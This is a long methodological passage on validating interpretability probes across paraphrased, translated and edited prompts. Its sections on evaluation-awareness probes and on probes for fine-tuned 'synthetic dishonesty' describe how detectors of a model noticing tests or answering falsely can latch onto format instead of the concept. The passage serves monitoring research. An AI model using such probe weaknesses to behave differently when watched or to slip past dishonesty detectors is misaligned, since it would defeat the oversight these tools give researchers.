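Natural prompts are still not sufficient by themselves. A random sample of conversations would contain few questions about killing a Python process, so it would be a weak test of whether a probe depends on the word "kill". Paired prompts supply many of these near misses. Probes trained on synthetic data can also work on other datasets, as the high-stakes probes did.

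Angdembay and colleagues recommend testing constructed examples against human-labelled ones before using them as a substitute. The test can be small. With 100 positive and 100 negative real prompts, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is precise enough to show that a probe that scored 0.9 on its own constructed pairs performs near chance on real prompts.

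## Why is each prompt given in several variants, and how is consistency measured?

If a probe flags a prompt as angry, a researcher can't tell from that prompt alone whether the probe responded to the anger or to the wording. Researchers therefore write several variants of each prompt and check that the probe's output changes only when it should. The minimal pairs in the previous section are one kind of variant, used to remove surface cues.

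### Which labels should change

The table shows variants of one prompt with labels for three concepts.

| Variant | Text | Anger | Threat | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | I'm furious that you're late again, and next time you're fired. | yes | yes | no |
| Paraphrase | You're late again, which makes me furious. Once more and I'll fire you. | yes | yes | no |
| Translation | Ich bin wütend, dass du schon wieder zu spät bist, und beim nächsten Mal fliegst du raus. | yes | yes | no |
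| Format change | im furious that youre late again and next time youre fired | yes | yes | no |
| Negation | I'm not angry that you're late again, but next time you're fired. | no | yes | no |
| Edit to the threat | I'm furious that you're late again, and next time please call. | yes | no | no |

An anger probe should give the same output for the original, the paraphrase, the translation and the format change. Its output should change for the negation, even though the text still contains the word "angry", but not when only the threat is removed. A threat probe should give the same output for the negation and a different one when the threat is removed. An edited text can therefore test both whether one probe's output changes and whether the other probes' outputs stay the same, but only if the prompt has labels for all the concepts.

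### CheckList and contrast sets

CheckList, a method introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), adapts this idea from software testing. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one place name with another, and checks that the model's answer stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make its sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed 21% of the tests with changed place names and 35% of those with added negative phrases. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the approach to in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

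Neither kind of test needs labels, because both compare two predictions. This saves annotation work, but a model that classified every tweet as neutral would pass all of these tests. CheckList therefore also includes minimum functionality tests, which are simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor."

For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers who knew a dataset well edited items from its test set, usually so that the correct label changed. They covered ten datasets, and for most of these an edit took one to three minutes. In one negative film review, "gags are copious" became "gags are hilarious", and a few similar changes made the whole review positive. As with minimal pairs, the wording that the two versions share can't reveal the label. The editors didn't look at a model's answers while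 they worked, to avoid tailoring the edits to that model's weaknesses.

An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Gardner and colleagues defined consistency as the share of these sets in which a model gets every item right. On film reviews, BERT was right on 93.8% of the original test items and 84.2% of the edited ones, and its consistency was 77.8%. In a sample of these reviews, people were right on 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edited versions, so the edited reviews were about as easy for people to judge.

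BERT was wrong on 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edits. If those errors never fell in the same pair, it would get both texts right in 78% of pairs, the lowest consistency possible at that accuracy. Its actual consistency was about that low, so it must have got at least one text right in almost every pair. A classifier whose answer doesn't change after an edit would produce this pattern, because the two texts have opposite labels and the same answer is right for exactly one of them.

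Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Failing one shows that a model has not learned the distinction, but passing doesn't show that it has, since nobody can write every possible edit.

### CEBaB: restaurant reviews edited one aspect at a time

CEBaB (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a close model for a concept-labelled prompt set because it tracks several labels per text, whereas contrast sets usually track one. The dataset started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers then edited each review to change how it described the food, service, ambiance or noise and keep everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Some edits instead removed any opinion about an aspect,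 for instance by deleting the mention of lobster.

The result was 15,089 texts. At $0.25 per edit, the 12,790 edits cost about $3,200. Five workers then labelled each text as positive, negative or unclear on each of the four aspects, and five workers rated the whole review from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the editor's goal.

That figure does not cover the other three aspects. Abraham and colleagues used the new labels instead of the instructions to find texts that differ in a single aspect. They paired texts from the same original only if the majority labels differed for one aspect and matched for the rest, which produced about 9,800 pairs.

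Even these pairs can differ in something that has no aspect label. For one review, an editor asked to make the ambiance negative wrote "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Editing the same review to hide the ambiance produced "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The labels differ only for ambiance, which is negative in the first text and not mentioned in the second. But the majority rating went from one star to five, because the edit also reversed the writer's general mood.

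Researchers can use the pairs to measure how much a concept affects a model's output. Changing what a review said about the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by an average of 1.84 stars, compared with 0.72 for noise. Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to test methods meant to predict such effects in a model. A simple baseline, which looks up a different review with the desired labels, did at least as well as most of them. TCAV, a method based on concept vectors, was no better than random at predicting the direction of the change in BERT's output, although it was at a disadvantage because it had no information about which way the editor had changed the aspect.

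### Successors to CEBaB

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) criticises CEBaB for having short texts and few concepts, with only simple relationships between the concepts. Its three datasets contain job interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and personal statements from job applicants. The texts average more than 300 words, and each dataset has at least eight concepts and between 932 and 1,317 pairs.

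The researchers start with an explicit causal model in which, for example, gender influences education and work experience. The model produces a value for every concept, and GPT-4o writes a text from those values, a template and the background of an invented author. To make a variant, the researchers change the value of one concept, update the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same background and template.

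Changing an applicant's gender in this way can also change the applicant's education. The resulting pair is useful for estimating the total effect of gender on a hiring model, but not for testing whether a probe can distinguish gender from education. That test requires the other concepts to stay the same, as in CEBaB. The labels in the newer datasets also come from the causal model rather than from readers, so they record what GPT-4o was supposed to write.

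How researchers make variants can affect their conclusions. Earlier work with CEBaB found that the best way to predict a concept's effect was to have a language model edit the text. On the newer datasets, Toker and colleagues found that looking up similar existing texts worked better. They suggest that language models do well on CEBaB because the models imitate human editors well.

### Why people should relabel the variants

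A paraphrase can fit some of the original prompt's labels but not others. For example, "Touch my car once more and I will break your hand" is angry and threatening. "Any further contact with my vehicle will result in a broken hand" makes the same threat, but some readers would no longer call it angry. If researchers reuse the label "angry" for the paraphrase and the probe's score drops, they will count the drop as an inconsistency even though the probe may be right. Format changes can cause the same problem, since putting a mild complaint in capital letters can make it sound furious.

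Targeted edits also have side effects. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had models rewrite reviews to reverse the opinion of one aspect. Simple prompting reversed the target in 84.8% of cases but left the other aspects unchanged in only 64.2%. Their method, which checks every aspect, raised these figures to 92.4% and 91.1%. Without the check on the other aspects, the first figure rose to 94.1% but the second fell to 69.6%, so measuring only the target would have favoured the worse edits. These are automatic measurements, and a classifier's mistakes may account for some of the apparent side effects.

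Annotators should therefore answer the question about every concept for every variant, without seeing the original or knowing what the editor intended. It also helps if editors don't label their own work. In CEBaB, editors accidentally labelled their own edits 642 times, but leaving out those workers' answers changed only 24 majority labels.

Relabelling can also improve the labels on the original prompts. *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text* (2025) describes a dataset of news sentences in which people rewrote causal claims to deny that one event caused another. The researchers avoided automatic rewriting because language models make mistakes with negation and might produce examples that are easy for models to recognise. Two annotators then relabelled the whole dataset, including the unchanged sentences, and found errors in the earlier labels.

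Some labels will differ between variants only because annotators make mistakes. Suppose a majority of three annotators is right 93.9% of the time, as in the earlier example with independent errors. Two variants with the same true label will then get different labels about 11% of the time (2 × 0.939 × 0.061). To estimate this rate, a researcher can have new annotators relabel some of the original prompts. If 11% of those labels change and 13% of the labels on paraphrases do, the paraphrasing has probably changed little.

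Relabelling every variant is expensive because 200 prompts in five variants, with three annotators and three concepts, require 9,000 answers, compared with 1,800 for one variant of each prompt. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) likewise describes human editing as slow and costly. Relabelling all the targeted edits but only a random sample of the paraphrases and format changes would cost less.

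### Measuring consistency in the answers

The simplest measure is accuracy for each variant, which shows whether, say, translations are harder than the originals. It doesn't show whether the errors fall on the same prompts. For that, we can use the share of prompts that a probe gets right in every variant.

Suppose a probe is 90% accurate on each of four variants. If its errors are independent, it gets all four right for 65.6% of prompts (0.9⁴). That share rises to 90% if the probe always fails on the same prompts, and falls to 60% if no prompt has more than one error. With ten variants and independent errors, the share would be 35%, so studies with different numbers of variants are not directly comparable on this measure.

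Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose comparing a model's consistency with what its accuracy would produce by chance. With *n* pairs of texts and *a* correct answers scattered at random, the probability of getting exactly *c* pairs fully right is

$$P(c\mid a)=\frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}2^{a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}.$$

The denominator counts all the ways to place the correct answers, and the numerator counts those that complete *c* pairs. Relative consistency is the probability that a random placement completes no more pairs than the model did. A value near 100% means that an equally accurate model with randomly scattered errors would rarely complete more pairs.

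They applied relative consistency to two of the models that Gardner and colleagues had tested. A grammar parser and a reading-comprehension model had almost the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%. But the parser answered 55% of the items correctly. A model with that accuracy would get both items right in about 31% of the pairs by chance, so the parser's relative consistency was close to 0. The reading-comprehension model answered only 40% of the items correctly, and its relative consistency was 98%.

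Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that the calculation assumes equally difficult items. In a real prompt set, errors will cluster on the harder prompts. A probe's consistency can then exceed the chance level simply because the probe fails on every version of those prompts.

A researcher can also measure how often two variants receive the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, calls this the pairwise agreement rate and reports its mean and standard deviation over all pairs of variants. Liu varied the wording of the instruction rather than the text to be labelled, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% across 20 wordings. The agreement rate can be calculated without labels, but it has the same weakness as raw agreement between annotators, because a probe that never reports a threat gets a perfect score.

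### Measuring consistency in scores and vectors

A probe's score can move a long way without crossing the threshold between "yes" and "no". To measure this, a researcher can calculate the standard deviation of the scores across the variants of each prompt. Whether a spread of 1 is large depends on how much the scores differ between prompts. The within-prompt correlation combines the two:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

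where σ_b is the standard deviation between prompts and σ_w is the standard deviation within them. If these are 2 and 1, ρ is 4/5, or 0.8. It is best to calculate ρ separately for angry and calm prompts. Otherwise a wide gap between the two groups will produce a high value even if the scores vary a lot from one wording to the next. This measure is suitable only for variants that should leave the label unchanged.

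The usual measure of consistency for concept vectors is the cosine between a vector built from one set of prompt variants and a vector built from another. The activations need centring first, because most of each activation is a constant that all texts share. With this constant left in, two arbitrary vectors have a cosine of 0.996, according to the documentation of *thinkies v3*, a collection of about 1.6 million concept vectors from the model Qwen3.6-27B. Subtracting the average activation removes the constant, as does taking the difference between prompts with and without the concept.

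The cosine also rises with the number of variants averaged into each vector, as reliability does with the number of annotators. The collection had 16 prompt templates per phrase, and a vector was kept if the average over eight templates had a cosine of at least 0.65 with the average over the other eight. The formula for averaging annotators implies that these averages would reach the threshold even if vectors from single templates had an average cosine of only about 0.19 with one another. A study should therefore report how many variants went into each vector.

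In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated disagreement between wordings from disagreement between topics. For each of 20 concepts, they used five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction to show the concept and one to avoid it, and combined each pair with 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. Only 1,000 of the 124,750 pairs of vectors share a question, so the average cosine over all pairs gives almost no information about whether the five wordings agree.

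They therefore also averaged the cosine between vectors from the same question and divided it by the overall average. A ratio near 1 means the direction is as stable across questions as across wordings, while a ratio of 2 would mean that different wordings of a question give largely similar directions but the direction changes from question to question. Concepts with higher ratios tended to be harder to steer with a single vector, with a correlation of −0.46 between the ratio and the best steering result Robertson and colleagues found. For such concepts, more varied topics might make the vector more general, but more paraphrases would not.

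### Keeping variants of a prompt together

All variants of a prompt have to be in the same set, either training or test. Suppose a researcher pools 200 prompts, each in five variants, and randomly assigns 20% of the texts to the test set. The chance that a test text has at least one other variant in the training data is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. A probe could then score well by recognising that a text is about the same late employee as one in its training data.

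With targeted edits, the same mistake can lower the score. If the training data contain the angry version and the test data the calm one, a probe that has memorised the topic will give the wrong answer. Whether the mistake raises or lowers the score depends on the mix of variants, and nobody can correct for it afterwards.

CEBaB keeps each original review and all its edits in the same split. Abraham and colleagues also released a smaller training set with one text from each group, 1,755 texts instead of 11,728, because a model trained on a review together with its edits could learn the effect of each edit directly. They did allow texts by the same editor to appear in both training and test data. To check whether this mattered, they trained a model to identify which of ten editors had written a text. It was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

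One rule for splitting the data probably makes the test easier. If even one version of a review had no majority label, all versions of that review went into the training data. The test set therefore contains only reviews for which every version had a majority label, so results on it may overstate performance on ambiguous text.

The rule about keeping variants together also applies when choosing a layer or a threshold on separate data, and when making a new version of an old dataset. The rewritten news dataset keeps the original splits so that a model trained on the old version isn't tested on rewritten versions of its training sentences.

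### How many observations a set of variants is worth

Two hundred prompts in five variants make 1,000 texts, but not 1,000 independent observations. With *n* prompts, *m* variants of each and a within-prompt correlation of ρ, the effective sample size for an average is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.8, the effective sample size is 1,000/4.2, or about 238. For accuracy, ρ is the correlation between being right on one variant and being right on another. If the probe is 90% accurate, treating the texts as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 1.9 percentage points, while the correct margin is 3.8. Even with unlimited variants, the effective sample size could not exceed 200/0.8, or 250. Collecting new prompts therefore makes the accuracy estimate more precise than rewriting old ones does.

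The correlation makes comparisons between variants more precise. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe is less accurate on translations than on originals. With 200 prompts in both versions and ρ = 0.8, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. With 200 originals and translations of 200 other prompts, the standard error would be 3.0 points, because some of the difference could come from one set of prompts being harder.

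A simple way to get the right margin in either case is to resample whole prompts, with all their variants, and recalculate the result each time. Unlike the formula, resampling does not assume that any two variants of a prompt are equally correlated.

### How a probe can be consistent and wrong

Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) note in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* that a language model's answers can be logically consistent but wrong. Probes and concept vectors can also give consistent but wrong results. According to the documentation of *thinkies v3*, agreement between templates doesn't show that a vector represents the concept named in its label.

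The earlier threat detector, which matched 92% of the anger labels, would score well on consistency even though it detects threats rather than anger. If someone writes four faithful paraphrases of every prompt, the threats will remain and the detector will give the same answer each time. Its accuracy will be 92% on each set of variants, it will classify every variant correctly for 92% of the prompts, and its pairwise agreement will be 100%. An anger detector that made a few scattered mistakes would look less consistent.

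Targeted edits can reveal the error, but paraphrases can't, because they preserve both the threat and the anger. If an editor removes only the threats from the 160 prompts that contain both concepts, the detector will label them all calm, and if the editor removes only the anger, it will label them all angry.

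## What have tests across prompt variants found?

Suppose a probe flags a prompt as angry but doesn't flag a paraphrase of it. The paraphrase may no longer be angry, in which case the probe is right and the original label no longer applies. If people confirm that the paraphrase is still angry, three explanations remain. The probe may have learned to detect something that accompanied anger in its training prompts but is missing from the paraphrase. The model's activations may no longer distinguish angry prompts from calm ones when they are worded in the new way. Or the model may still represent the anger, but with a different pattern of activations for each kind of wording.

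### Transferred, retrained and pooled probes

Researchers can train a probe on the original prompts and test it on the variants (a transferred probe), or train a new probe on some of the variants and test it on others (a retrained probe). The two tests measure different things. Suppose anger raises the first number in the activations of English prompts but the second in German prompts. A probe trained on English uses only the first number, so it scores at chance on German, while a probe retrained on German prompts classifies other German prompts perfectly.

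A pooled probe, trained on English and German together, can detect anger in both languages by adding the first two numbers, even though the model has no shared representation of anger. Testing the probe on Spanish prompts would reveal this, because it scores at chance on them. If a fourth number rose with anger in every language, the pooled probe could use it and would work on Spanish too. An English probe that had ignored that number would then be a poor probe.

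| Explanation | Transferred probe | Retrained probe | Pooled probe on a new kind of variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe is poor | Fails | Works | Works |
| The representation differs by context | Fails | Works | Fails |
| The representation is fragile | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Real results are hard to interpret because a retrained probe can succeed by using a surface cue in the variants, or fail because it has too little training data.

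### True and false statements in unfamiliar wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues took true and false statements from four datasets and made most of them look less like ordinary text. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, reordered the words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. The study covered ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and over 2,000 probes.

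Earlier studies had shown that truth probes often fail when transferred to new datasets, but the fault could have been in the probes rather than in the models' representations. To test the representations, Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of the statements. If a probe trained on misspelt statements still can't separate the true ones from the false ones, a mismatch between its training and test texts doesn't explain the failure.

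They measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, this is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right),$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC started at 0.96 or higher on the simplest dataset, which has plain statements about topics such as cities and animals. It fell as perplexity rose, both on that dataset and on the three harder ones. Llama 3.2 1B reached only 0.59 on the unaltered statements.

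Haller and colleagues summarised each decline as a slope, where a more negative number means a faster loss of AUROC. They also asked each model directly whether statements were correct and calculated the slope for its answers. The table shows some of the slopes on the simplest dataset.

| Model | Probe (a small neural network) | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 |
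| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 |

These slopes are hard to compare between models. The paper describes them as standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, and the lowest in the paper is −5.30. If the slopes depend on the range of perplexity, a model with fairly low perplexity on all the texts could have a steeper slope for the same loss of AUROC.

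Comparing the two columns for one model is safer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the probe's AUROC fell about four times as steeply as that of the model's own answers. A model that still answers correctly must have usable information about whether the statement is true, at least when asked. Some of the probe's decline may therefore come from where and how it read the activations. Haller and colleagues chose the layer using unaltered statements and read only the last token, which is a different word when the word order changes. The 70B model's activations also contain twice as many numbers per token as the 8B model's, so a probe needs more examples to find the useful ones.

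The slopes for the two Gemma models were close to zero on most datasets, so the decline was not universal. A flat slope can mean that a representation is stable or that the AUROC started too low to fall much.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes fail when transferred to negated statements. Probes retrained on negated statements did as well on them as on the originals, so Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the probes. However, negation reversed the truth value of every statement in the set. If a model ignored the word "not", its activations would still separate the same two groups of statements, and a new probe could get every label right by swapping "true" and "false". Llama 3.1 8B's own answers got worse under negation, which fits that possibility. A set that mixed negated and ordinary statements would test it.

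Translation lowered the AUROC sharply without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, can't explain the whole pattern. Wrong labels might explain part of it, since a mistranslation can change whether a statement is true. The statements were machine-translated, and Haller and colleagues don't report having people check the translations. A typo can also make a true statement false if it changes a digit in a date.

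The slopes were about as steep on exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, so gaps in the model's knowledge don't explain the decline either. The slopes varied by topic. World history and sociology had similar AUROCs on unaltered questions (0.83 and 0.80), but the slope was −2.04 for history and −0.57 for sociology, possibly because the history questions were over ten times as long.

### A probe for tests that detected exam questions

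Researchers have built probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model detects that it is being tested. They usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separately varied the purpose and format of texts given to Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns of the table show the share of texts that each probe classified as evaluations.

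| Text | Source | Label | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Line of dialogue | MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request | ShareGPT | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request rewritten as an exam question | ShareGPT | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was trained only on 1,076 exam questions and 1,076 user requests of matched length. Another language model rewrote suitable requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without the exam layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

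Devbunova then trained a probe on all four kinds of text and tested it on a held-out fifth of the texts. False alarms on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the underlying concept.

The probe may instead have learned to recognise the datasets. Every text from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual has the label "evaluation", and every text from ShareGPT has the label "ordinary use". The test texts come from the same sources as the training texts, so a probe could get every label right by recognising the style of each source.

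The MuTual result makes this more likely. MuTual tests reasoning about dialogues, but Devbunova used only the first line of each one. A reader usually couldn't tell from that line that it came from a test, yet the new probe classified all of these lines as evaluations. It also classified none of 920 prompts from two collections of safety tests as evaluations, but this is weaker evidence because those prompts look like requests from malicious users.

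To find out which explanation is right, a researcher could train probes on some sources and test them on others, such as dialogue tests other than MuTual and user requests from outside ShareGPT. The researcher would also have to keep each request and its rewritten version together in either the training set or the test set, and Devbunova doesn't say whether this was done. The experiment used only linear probes on one model.

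*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this design. Its probe uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair is worded as a test and the other as ordinary use. The four test datasets are separate from these pairs, so the probe can't have been fitted to them. But these datasets still differ in format, since one contains user conversations and another contains maths problems.

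The same difficulty affects the 36-framing experiment described at the start. Noël scored the vectors on a common dataset in which the evaluation examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the non-evaluation examples are real user requests. Even a direction built to contain no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

Noël's results mostly suggest that the measurement method is poor. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. In a further analysis, details that published descriptions leave open, such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop, accounted for 27.5%. About 27% of the variation in the vectors was shared by all framings, while 40% was specific to the wording that announced a test and 32% to the wording that suggested ordinary use. A model may therefore represent evaluation in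 a stable way that a vector from any one framing captures poorly.

### A drop that paraphrasing may not have caused

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026), a study of "synthetic dishonesty", reports a large fall in a probe's AUROC on paraphrased prompts, which seems to show that the probe depends on wording. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy was trained on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A linear probe separated the two copies' activations with an AUROC above 0.999 for all five models.

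Zolfaghari next paraphrased 106 held-out questions in three ways and applied a direction learned from original questions. The AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and kind of paraphrase. If each question supplied one example from each copy, the standard error near chance is about 0.04, so several scores are indistinguishable from guessing.

Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the questions are phrased. But the paper gives no score for the same 106 questions in their original wording. The scores above 0.999 come from the main experiment, and the paraphrase test may have used differently fine-tuned copies, because Zolfaghari had lost access to the original computing environment. The wording may therefore not be the only difference between the two tests.

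Two other results suggest that something other than wording caused the low scores. First, the kind of paraphrase made almost no difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.59 after replacing individual words, 0.59 after restructuring the sentences and 0.58 after translating them to another language and back. If wording were the cause, replacing a few words should usually lower the score less than restructuring the sentence. Second, in the main experiment, the probes scored above 0.99 on MMLU exam questions for four of the five models, although these questions differ from TruthfulQA far more than a paraphrase does.

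The probe may also have detected something other than dishonesty. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning therefore leaves a strong trace even when the data has nothing to do with honesty. The direction of this trace had an average cosine below 0.05 with the dishonesty direction. Zolfaghari takes this as some evidence that the two are mostly separate. However, fine-tuning could leave a different trace in a different pair of copies, so the low cosine doesn't rule out that the dishonesty direction is also largely a trace of fine-tuning.

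Scoring the 106 original questions with the same copies and the same direction would show whether paraphrasing caused the drop. The AUROC would be near 1 if it did and near 0.55 if it did not.

### Vectors that drive a task and vectors that stay stable

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that a model can have two representations of the same concept, one that depends on the prompt's format and one that mostly doesn't. They studied seven relations between words, including opposites, plurals and past tenses. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "hot" followed by "cold", and the model had to continue the pattern. The prompts came in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, and multiple choice in English. They used 50 prompts for each relation in each format, 1,050 in total, and tested four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.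 Two words remain opposites in a multiple-choice question, so changed labels are unlikely to explain differences between formats.

The researchers examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. To find which heads matter most for the task, they scrambled the examples in a prompt to remove the pattern. They then replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They added up the outputs of the most influential heads to get a function vector.

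Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that respond to the relation regardless of the prompt's format. They compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts, and ranked a head highly if its outputs were more alike when the two prompts had the same relation than when they had different ones. They call the sum of the top-ranked heads' outputs a concept vector. This report calls it a "stable vector" because "concept vector" also has a more general meaning.

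Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within one type of format, they were very similar across prompts, with an average cosine of 0.90. The stable vectors grouped mainly by relation, partly because the researchers had selected the attention heads for this property.

The two lists had none of their top five heads in common in any of the models. But their top 100 heads had between 6 and 39 in common, about three to seven times as many as would be expected by chance.

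Steering provides a more independent test. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three pairs of opposites followed by two English words with their French translations. The models tended to continue with a translation, and the researchers tried to steer them back to opposites. The table shows which token's probability increased most with steering, in percentage points, when Llama 3.1 70B continued from "salty".

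| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Stable vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | Start of a French opposite, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vectors retained the language or layout of the prompts they came from. Across the other relations and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the prompt formats matched, while stable vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

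A low cosine between formats doesn't mean that the model uses separate mechanisms for them. Moving head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled English open-ended prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, and three of the top five heads were the same as before. The reverse transfer had an effect of only 0.02.

The function vectors fit the explanation that a representation differs by context, but the stable vectors show that this needn't apply to the whole model. A probe that reads the stable heads could look consistent across formats even if a vector built from the heads that drive the answers does not. But the stable heads did not appear to drive the answers in any of the transfer experiments, and steering with their vectors had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Consistency across formats therefore doesn't reliably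 show which representation the model uses. These experiments cover relations between words, so they don't establish whether concepts such as anger also have both kinds of representation.

### When rewording made little difference

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, kept each text the same and reworded the question about it. They recorded the activations for a sentence alone, then trained a linear probe to predict how the model would answer a question about it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe worked equally well whether the model had to judge a statement as True/False, Yes/No or Valid/Invalid. When the question was which language a sentence was in, asking it in Spanish or Chinese made little difference, but asking it in Italian lowered the probe's F1 by 6.7 points. The results for Gemma 2 2B varied more, especially for the truth question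 in the early layers.

This is weak evidence that representations are stable. Valer and colleagues varied the phrasing of the question but never the sentence, so the sentence's activations were the same in every condition. They trained a new probe for each phrasing, and only the answers it had to predict could change. The experiment shows that one set of activations can predict the answers to several versions of a question, but it didn't test what happens when the sentence is reworded.

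In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across eleven models. In a test with five paraphrases of each answer, the AUROC was 0.926 on questions the probe had not been trained on. The training data may have included paraphrases of other answers, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the probe works on new kinds of wording.

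The result is compatible with the decline that Haller and colleagues found. A good paraphrase is still ordinary text, unlike a statement with a stray punctuation mark every five characters. Haller and colleagues did not test paraphrases, because it is hard to automatically generate ones that keep the meaning but are unfamiliar enough.

Changing the dataset hurt the probes' performance much more than paraphrasing did. On HaluEval, another set of correct and incorrect answers, the TruthfulQA probes had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe retrained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Cho and colleagues conclude that the information was present but lay along a different direction. A surface cue in HaluEval could also help a retrained probe, so the 0.99 doesn't by itself show that both datasets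 measure the same concept.

They also ran the pooled test, using three other question sets. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on these sets. When they trained probes on several datasets and tested them on a held-out one, the averages rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. For these models, much of the original failure came from a poor probe, since training on more varied data produced a direction that also worked on an unseen dataset.

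Pooling barely helped the three GPT-2 models, whose average stayed at 0.56 or below. Retrained probes still reached at least 0.61 on every dataset, which is consistent with a representation that differs by context. The GPT-2 models are smaller than the others and have had no instruction tuning, so Cho and colleagues can't tell which difference is responsible.

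## Are human labels the truth about what a model represents?

A probe can agree with human labels in every wording and language and still be wrong about the model. An annotator who labels a prompt as angry records how a person reads the text. "The model represents anger" is a claim about the model's activations, and "the model believes this" and "the model is lying" are stronger claims about its state. The annotator's label can be correct without supporting any of these claims.

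The model may lack information that the annotator has. Suppose a tenth of the statements in a set concern events after the model's training data ended, and the model is wrong about all of them. A perfect detector of what the model represents as true would agree with only 90% of the truth labels, and the researcher would count the other 10% as the detector's mistakes.

The model may also use different categories from people. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) use the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of bushes that share the outline of an elephant but have different twigs inside. Similarly, two models could sort angry prompts from calm ones exactly as people do, one with a single direction for anger and the other with dozens of narrower patterns, such as one for anger about lateness.

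A model can represent a concept in a text without being in the corresponding state, just as a novelist can keep track of a character's anger while feeling calm. A model that reads a furious letter needs information about the writer's anger to predict the next sentence.

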